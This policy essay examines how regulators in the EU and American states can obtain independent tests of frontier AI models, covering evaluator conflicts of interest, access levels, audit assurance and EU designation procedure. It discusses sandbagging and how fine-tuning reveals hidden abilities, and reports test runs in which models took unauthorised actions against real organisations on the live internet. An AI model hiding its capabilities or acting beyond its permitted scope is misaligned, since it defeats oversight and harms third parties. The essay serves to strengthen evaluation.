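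Suppose the Commission appoints two experts from its list to test Larch, and one had a consulting contract with a rival developer eight months ago. The Commission has to consider that contract but may appoint the expert anyway. Larch's developer can object in writing, and the Commission may then end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. (The removal clause cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, apparently a drafting error.) The Commission may also remove an expert if a material change casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

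The high standard of proof is sensible, because a provider could otherwise delay a test by objecting to one expert after another. But Article 3 gives only providers the right to object, and a provider has no reason to complain about an expert who is too friendly to it. Publishing the declarations of interest would let other people raise that problem, but Article 3 does not itself require publication.

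Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute about the March 2026 draft, called its independence criteria narrower and weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its restrictions also cover consulting and advisory roles, even without pay or a formal contract. The European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare investments, jobs, consultancies, research funding, patents and other interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish the declarations. The draft left out research grants, free computing access and advisory board seats, which are common ties in AI research. It also had no declaration of interest, but the Commission added one to the final text.

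Uuk's own proposals are more lenient at first than this criticism suggests. Until 2 August 2028, past ties would not restrict who could evaluate models, even for people coming straight from an AI company, because so few others have the skills. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. The Commission would consider ties between one and three years old only if they were with the provider under evaluation. Experts would publish declarations covering three years and including close family. Both before and after the 2028 date, they would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job or forming other ties with a provider.

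The waiting period seems the most valuable of these ideas, because it deals with evaluators who go easy on a model in the hope of a job and excludes nobody who has the skills now. The final regulation has no such rule for evaluators. However, outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's files on a provider's behalf must tell the Commission if they join that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation. That rule exists to protect confidential documents, but it shows that the Commission could keep track of evaluators' later jobs too.

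### Evaluators who work inside the company

In an embedded evaluation, independent outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. That definition comes from the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, for an online workshop in January 2027.

The extra time matters a lot for elicitation. METR had about ten days with early versions of o1 and was still making substantial gains when it stopped. An embedded team could test the model at several stages of training, ask the engineers why a run failed, and use the company's best agent software. It could also examine models that the company uses only internally.

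Companies have started to accept the idea. Several of their leaders called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, answered the companies' calls with five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
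2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company may remove sensitive details, but only for a limited time and on narrow grounds.
4. The company does not retaliate, and evaluators can count on their funding after an unwelcome finding.
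5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and several heads of evaluation groups that would get the access and the work. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader outside scrutiny. The AI Office cites the letter alongside a white paper from GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. As an example of what a proposal could cover, it points applicants to the *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

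The January workshop will discuss most of the points the letter leaves open. The AI Office asks whether access should be continuous or periodic, who settles disputes about widening the evaluation, on what grounds a provider may delay publication, and how a report should show that something is missing from it. It also raises the possibility of public qualification tiers for embedded evaluators, which the office itself might grade.

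The main danger is that evaluators who spend a year in a company's offices come to think like its staff. The AI Office mentions two remedies, cooling-off periods and rotating the evaluators. Much of the benefit of embedding comes from knowing the company's systems well, but rotation means each new evaluator has to learn them. Staggering the changes, so that some of the team always stays, would keep most of that knowledge.

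Hungary has proposed sending EU safety teams into the labs. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, mentions this proposal but argues that access is only a first step. Providers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper would have providers record such choices in a public taxonomy but leave them free to choose. For Larch, an entry might show that the developer chose one attempt per exercise, which an outsider would need to know.

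### Who pays, who grants access and who hires whom

Most rules on evaluators' pay forbid fees that depend on the result. Such rules are easy to write, but they miss the larger incentive, which is the prospect of future contracts. Suppose a satisfied client has a 90% chance of renewing an evaluator's contract each year, which gives the evaluator an average of nine more contracts. If an unwelcome finding cuts that chance to 50%, the average falls to one. The evaluator loses eight contracts' worth of expected income, even though its fee for the current test is the same whatever it finds. The risk of losing future access to models creates the same incentive, even for an evaluator that takes no money.

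The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the work, an evaluator would risk much less by annoying one developer. The clearinghouse would also need protection from the companies that financed it, such as a fee fixed by law.

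Evaluators' past or prospective jobs can also create conflicts of interest. The checklist for AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the provider or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the company last month, or who holds a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's example is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job but the answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Readers could learn of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites, but the checklist did not cover them.

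A less obvious problem arises when a developer's competitor owns a stake in the evaluator. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. In medicine, Bak-Coleman notes, two American heart associations let panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an evaluation could let people with ties to a competitor help with elicitation, where a higher score is evidence of capability no matter who obtained it, and leave the written conclusions to others.

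Bak-Coleman is a severe critic who regards many of these evaluations as captured. The examples show gaps in the disclosure rules but do not establish that any finding was biased. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose conflicts of interest.

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. A company can have good reasons to control how staff share sensitive information, but it can also use that control to hide something awkward from an evaluator. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who speak to them. A law or contract could protect those employees by specifying, before a test begins, what they may tell the evaluator, and by barring the company from punishing anyone who stays within those limits.

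### Verification organisations in the American states

Some American states are trying to create a profession of AI auditors. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organisation. Applicants will have to disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. Auditors may accept market-rate fees from the company they assess, but not fees that depend on the result.

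The scheme is voluntary, as the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, emphasises. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that a certified developer would originally have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if sued for injury or property damage. In the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case. Dropping the presumption removed a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also most of the reason to get certified. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the non-profit behind the scheme, was looking for lawmakers in other states to introduce similar bills.

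A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting "covered" audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

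A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is mostly a check on procedures, so an auditor might confirm that the developer had a testing policy, followed it and recorded the score of 30 correctly, yet still miss Larch's problem. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verifiers should instead examine the models with their own tools, as in a crash test. SB 813 allows for this, since the agency must consider whether an organisation can assess a model's risks, but it does not set a standard for elicitation.

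Illinois has gone further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bills, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

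Virginia and New York are at earlier stages. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of verification organisations, due by 1 November 2026, that will include whether to license them. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027. In New York, a bill on third-party verifiers went to committee on 29 July, the day it was introduced (New York State Assembly, 2026). Licensing in the strict sense is therefore still only a proposal. California has enacted designation and registration, but these will not fully operate until 2028 and 2029.

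The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on a client's books, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. The example also weakens the comparison, because Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen, and the risk to the firm's reputation did not prevent the failure. Accountants also have settled standards for correct accounts, but in AI it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

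### Are there enough evaluators?

There are probably too few outside testers if every systemic-risk model needs outside tests. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its workshop, which gives some idea of the field's size, though it doesn't include everyone. Suppose 40 models each need an external test for each of the Code's four risks twice a year. That makes 320 tests a year. If each of the 20 organisations could complete one test a month, they would manage 240. Both assumptions are invented, and one test a month is generous, since a serious test takes weeks and few groups cover biology, hacking and loss of control equally well.

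Strict independence rules make the shortage of evaluators worse in the short run, because many of the people who know how to elicit frontier models' capabilities learned it at one of the companies that build them. Uuk recommends that the Commission fund evaluation groups, train people, and keep a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office. These measures would take years to have much effect.

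Until then, regulators should reserve independent testers for the models whose tier is most likely to change on a second attempt. These include those that score just below a threshold, those with implausibly low scores for their size, and those whose providers want to leave the upper tier. The developer's report of a single attempt with no tools should be enough to qualify Larch for independent testing, even if its score of 30 seems too far below the threshold of 50. An official can check that report in a few minutes without running the model.

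## How can a regulator verify the results?

A regulator can read the developer's report, repeat some of the developer's tests, or run new tests of its own. The first two mostly show whether the developer did what it reported. To find out whether the model can do more than the developer found, the regulator usually needs to run new tests using methods the developer didn't try, which requires good access to the model.

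### Reading, repeating and testing afresh

The easiest check is to read the developer's report. This would have been enough to raise doubts about Larch, the hypothetical model that solved 30 of 100 hacking exercises in its developer's test and 62 in a better one. If the report describes the set-up, an official can see that the developer used a plain prompt and one attempt. But a reader can't detect a false figure that agrees with the others, or a software fault that the developer never noticed.

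The AI Office has started by asking providers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent requests to the two companies after their models hacked outside organisations. The office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, so it asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

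A regulator can check for invented figures and selective reporting by repeating a sample of the developer's tests with the developer's own prompts, tools and budget. Suppose a developer has misreported 5 of its 40 tests. If the regulator repeats eight at random, it has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. If the developer has misreported only the test that decides the tier, the chance of including it is 20%. The regulator should always repeat the tests that matter most for the tier and pick the others at random.

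A repeated test will rarely give the same score. If Larch has a 30% chance of solving each exercise, two runs without cheating can differ by about 12 exercises through luck. So while a rise from 30 to 38 would not be evidence of cheating, a rise to 62 with an identical set-up would need an explanation. However, repeating Larch's first test exactly would not show that the elicitation was weak.

Fresh tests can also show that a score is too high. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public exploit-writing test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Repeating the public test would presumably have produced 100% again. Memorised answers may not explain the whole difference, since the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

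Running new tests is the most expensive check, and it can be dangerous. In July 2026 UK AISI compared an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. A regulator that tests hacking ability needs to contain the models as carefully as a developer should.

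| Possible error | Reading the report | Repeating the test | Testing afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prompt, missing tools or too few attempts | Catches it if the report describes the set-up | Misses it | Catches it if the new tester is more skilled |
| False or selective figures | Catches only inconsistencies | Catches them in the tests it repeats | Often catches them |
| Faulty test software | Rarely catches it | Catches it only with different software | Usually catches it |
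| Memorised answers | Rarely catches them | Misses them | Catches them with new exercises |
| Sandbagging | Misses it | Misses it | Sometimes catches it, especially with further training |
| Exercises unlike the real danger | Sometimes catches them | Misses them | Catches them only if the new exercises are better |

### What does deeper access add?

Outside testers often get little access and little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds of access testers could receive and what each adds.

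With black-box access, a tester sends the model prompts and reads its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. The developer can also provide versions from different stages of training, a version without refusals, and a way to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. This access would have been enough to get 62 from Larch. The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on which techniques the tester thinks of.

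Grey-box access lets the tester fine-tune the model on chosen data and see the probability it assigns to each next token. Suppose a model gives the right one-letter answer 2% of the time. A tester who asks 60 times has a 30% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98⁶⁰), but can read the 2% immediately from the token probabilities. Fine-tuning probably matters more for classification. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden abilities, which a tester limited to prompts could not have done.

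With white-box access, a tester can inspect and change the model's internal calculations and train the model towards any goal. This offers more ways to find hidden capabilities, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried it on closed models. Taylor and colleagues' probes of model internals also reacted to harmless behaviour, so it isn't clear how much white-box access would improve a decision about a model's tier.

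Testers also need information and time. A tester who knows the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can tell whether those instructions caused a refusal. Seeing the developer's agent software and past results lets the tester start where the developer stopped. The external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, far less than the 20 business days in the Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels:

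| Access level | The model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, earlier versions, a version without refusals, filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings and filter responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
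| AL3 | Adds full access to internal calculations and training with a custom goal | Adds full internal reports, agent software design and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Very capable models whose release depends on the result |

The Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum that signatories must provide, and think the leading companies could provide AL2 today. For a model close to a capability threshold, AL2 seems the right legal minimum, because a tester who can't fine-tune the model has no good way to rule out sandbagging.

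### What may an auditor claim?

Access levels describe what a tester receives, while assurance levels describe how far other people can rely on the tester's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits that cover a developer's security and decision-making as well as its models.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could claim | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
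|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly with queries and the company's own statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
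| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuously, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

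The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and, with heavy investment, AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

A higher assurance level doesn't guarantee a higher score. An AAL-2 auditor could truthfully report having reproduced Larch's score of 30 and found that the developer followed its release procedure. AAL-2 also includes extensive extra testing and a search for sandbagging, which should reveal the 62, but nobody could tell from the auditor's report how hard the auditor had tried. A law that relies on audits should therefore specify what the auditor must conclude as well as the assurance level. For Larch, the auditor might have to state that a trained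 programmer with public tools and $1,000 per exercise would be unlikely to get the model to score above 50.

### What can the European Commission demand?

The AI Act's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate EU-wide risks from a systemic-risk model, particularly after a qualified alert. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

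The power to investigate systemic risks is hard to use on a model like Larch, because it covers only systemic-risk models and the AI Office would need the test to find out whether Larch is one. The power to check compliance looks more useful. The AI Office could examine whether Larch's developer had broken its duty to notify the Commission of high-impact capabilities, and evaluate the model if the documents weren't enough to decide. No court appears to have ruled on whether the power can be used this way.

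Under Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can demand every kind of access the provider's employees have, and isn't limited to those, so it could order something close to AL3.

The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed. Otherwise, a provider could grant full access but make it too slow to use. For example, 50 attempts at each of Larch's 100 exercises, at 20 minutes per attempt, would take 69 days if run one at a time but less than a day and a half if run 50 at a time.

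The Commission may require the provider to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read those logs would see the secret exercises and could train its next model on them. But without logs, the provider has less evidence to dispute the score, so the Commission should keep its own complete record.

Article 2 doesn't mention fine-tuning or a version of the model without refusals. Its list is open-ended, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can fine-tune a model, so the Commission can probably obtain both. Naming both in the decision would still be safer. No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known yet, so there is no public record of how providers respond.

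Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A tier law could apply the same rule by counting such a refusal as evidence for the upper tier. A fine alone might cost some providers less than the duties they would face after an honest test.

### The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its top cyber rating, "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The institute built this test itself, so it was running a new test rather than repeating OpenAI's work. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

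Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. UK AISI deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in earlier simulations, but it did not leave one in Zero Energy.

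Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research area. UK AISI gave it the goal but no advice on how to reach it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
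| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which puts the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate there at about 78%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price per run, all 12 would have cost about $2,000 in model usage. The main expense was the network, which took five months to design, build and secure.

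A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. UK AISI's support for the rating rests on the second criterion. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen in its simulations before. A test on one simulated network can't show whether the models could exploit unknown flaws in many real systems.

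The test had several limits, which affect the conclusion in different ways:

- UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is right for measuring capability, but the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released models.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to attacks, so the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection.
- UK AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
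- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

The router mistake weakens the support for OpenAI's rating most, because an attack that begins with inside access isn't quite an attack from start to finish. A provider contesting a legal classification would certainly raise it. The result is still strong evidence of an unusual capability, because the models had no login and no planted route. UK AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from attacks that start with access already gained.

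GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are limited evidence of what the model cannot do. UK AISI acknowledged that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. UK AISI also described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better agent software or larger budgets could improve on them.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November and said it had launched the model with tighter safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the weights also changed.

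A model's name doesn't reliably identify it, because developers can give several versions the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier version completed a simulated corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A regulator that had tested only the earlier version could have missed that ability.

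Longer tests make this problem worse, because the developer may keep changing the model while the tester works. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days the tested version may be too different from the released one.

An inspector with access to the provider's infrastructure could compare a cryptographic hash of the tested model's weights with that of the model serving customers to see whether the weights have changed. A hash is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. The check would flag even a harmless correction, and it doesn't cover the tools, prompts and filters around the model.

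Brundage and colleagues suggest a looser check for AAL-2, in which auditors build a statistical signature of the audited model and see whether the released model matches it. Auditors who do this by comparing answers to ordinary prompts may miss a narrow skill, such as hacking, that the developer added later. A better method is to use the hash to detect any change, then rerun a few of the dangerous tasks to see whether the change matters.

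Brundage and colleagues would also attach each certificate to a particular model version, set of safeguards and method of release, and let the certificate lapse after a material change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

The provider should also keep a copy of every version tested for classification. If an outside expert gets a score of 62 from Larch a year later and the original version no longer exists, nobody can show whether the first test was weak or the model had improved. The tier would be the same either way, but only a weak first test would be a reason to doubt the developer's other results.

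### Protecting trade secrets and dangerous results

Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and a tester who works with several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can probably handle these risks. Testers can use the model on the developer's own servers, through temporary accounts that give them access only to the files they need, with a record of everything they open.

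A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer, could let a tester use a model without being able to copy it, while preventing the developer from reading the test questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

In EU proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its claim of secrecy for each document. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This discourages companies from marking everything secret.

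The disclosure rules are less suited to dangerous test results. A provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's file without redactions. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, if the harm to whoever submitted it outweighs the provider's right to defend itself. But disclosing a working cyberattack would mostly endanger other people, and the comparison doesn't count harm to them. The regulation does allow disclosure at the Commission's premises, where the experts could examine the attack without taking a copy. The public could still see the score, set-up, cost and limits, as in the Zero Energy report.

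### What if two competent testers disagree?

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, concludes that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened network in every completed run.

Both findings may be correct. "Hardened" has no agreed meaning. Zero Energy had no defenders and accidentally gave the models extra access. The lack of defenders may explain the difference, since a model that attacks well but hides poorly would do best on a network that nobody is watching. In Irregular's own tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack exercises but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The two testers may also have used different versions, tools or budgets.

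When testers measure the same ability, a valid success should count for more than a failure, because the failure may only reflect weak elicitation. But always taking the highest score would put some models in the upper tier by luck. Suppose Larch could solve only 46% of all possible exercises with the best available set-up, and five equally good testers each gave it a different random sample of 100. Their highest score would average about 52, just above the threshold of 50. The regulator should rerun the highest-scoring set-up on fresh exercises before relying on its score.

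The testers should also exchange their prompts, tools and records, and run each other's set-ups on the same version of the model. If both get 30 with the plain prompt and 62 with the command line, their results differed because of elicitation, and the regulator should use the 62. If one can't reproduce the other's result, the regulator should look for leaked answers, a different model version or a mistake like the one in Zero Energy's router.

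The regulator itself has to resolve disagreements about what a test means, such as whether an unwatched network counts as hardened, because more runs won't settle them. Its decision has to include reasons and should preferably come by a fixed deadline. Until then, the model should stay in a provisional upper tier. Otherwise, a provider could delay its duties by hiring a second tester to disagree with the first.

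## How does EU law reclassify a model when a new capability is found?

The European Commission can move a general-purpose model into the upper tier through an official decision about that model, called a designation. It can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The AI Office has two weeks to respond to a complete alert, but the law sets no deadline for the designation. As of early December 2026, no alert or designation has become public.

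The developer of Larch, the invented model from the hacking example, trained it with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's compute threshold, and reported that it solved 30 of 100 exercises. Suppose a panel member now gives Larch a command line and ten attempts, and it solves 62, while the best models on the market solve 60 with the same set-up.

### From one member's concern to an alert

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the panel's procedure. A member can start preparing an alert at any time without asking the AI Office. But the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so this member would test Larch unpaid.

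The member may also want the developer's own test records. *Article 91* of the AI Act, which RGPD reproduces online, lets the panel ask the Commission to request them. Only a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, can make the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the panel's chair, so a member who starts an alert alone needs the Commission to appoint them rapporteur before they can make the request.

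The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers only what is necessary. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, and must give reasons if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may read them.

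To issue an alert, the panel needs a simple majority of all its members, which is 31 of 60 even if only 40 vote. The panel's rules can make this easier through a silence procedure, which typically counts members who don't object as agreeing. At least 28 of the 31 will not have seen the developer's documents and will have to rely on what members who have seen them can share.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a problem to send an alert. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. A good alert about Larch would also include the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind both its 62 and the leading models' 60, so that the AI Office could tell whether the comparison was fair.

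### Which kind of alert can lead to designation?

Article 90(1) gives the panel two grounds for an alert. Point (a) covers a model that poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", and point (b) covers a model that meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. Larch's score fits point (b) better because it is good evidence that Larch can hack about as well as the leading models, but it doesn't show a particular danger to the EU.

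*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text as amended in July 2026, sets out the rules on designation. Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model after an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)". It doesn't mention point (b), although that is the one about classification.

Other parts of the Act suggest that this is a drafting mistake. Article 51(1)(b), as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to a qualified alert without specifying a ground. Recital 113, in the Act's preamble, describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that "should possibly be classified" in the upper tier (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 113*). *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) also treats an alert on either ground as a possible route to designation.

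The gap should matter little in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and use a point (b) alert as evidence. The Commission should then state in its decision that it is acting on its own initiative. Otherwise, the developer could argue that the panel sent the wrong kind of alert. The panel can also cite both grounds when it has evidence for both.

The last sentence of Article 52(1) offers another route, by letting the Commission designate a model that the provider has not reported. The duty to report begins once a provider knows that it is building one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Larch's developer would reply that it didn't know, because its own test gave 30. Article 52(4) avoids that dispute because it applies whether or not the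 developer should have notified anyone.

### How long could it take?

The table follows Larch from the member's first test to the end of the procedure. The time limits come from the law, and the durations in the last column are invented.

| Step | Who acts | Legal time limit | Time for Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model and draft an alert | Panel member | None | 4 weeks |
| Authorise a request for the developer's records | At least 20 members | None | 1 week |
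| Decide on that request | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete request | 2 weeks |
| Supply the records | Provider | Set by the Commission in each case | 4 weeks |
| Vote on the alert | At least 31 members | None | 2 weeks |
| Respond to the alert | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | 2 weeks |
| Evaluate the model | AI Office or appointed experts | None overall | 12 weeks |
| Designate the model | Commission | None | 4 weeks |
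| Add it to the published list | Commission | None | – |
| Request a reassessment | Provider | At least six months after designation | – |
| Answer the request | Commission | None | – |

Designation takes 31 weeks in this example, and the law sets a maximum for only four of them. Even those four could take longer if the AI Office asks the panel for more information, because the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives, and the two-week period starts later.

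The AI Office must respond to an alert either by closing it or by launching measures under Articles 91 to 93, which are requests for information, evaluations of the model, and requests that the provider take particular steps. It must inform the AI Board before launching any of these measures. It doesn't have to give reasons for closing an alert, but it must give them when it turns down one of the panel's information requests.

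Designation is not one of the possible responses to an alert. Even if the panel's evidence against Larch were overwhelming, the AI Office would apparently still have to launch one of the measures or close the alert, and the Commission would designate Larch in a separate decision. Requiring the Commission to decide on designation within, say, three months of a complete alert would make the procedure much more predictable.

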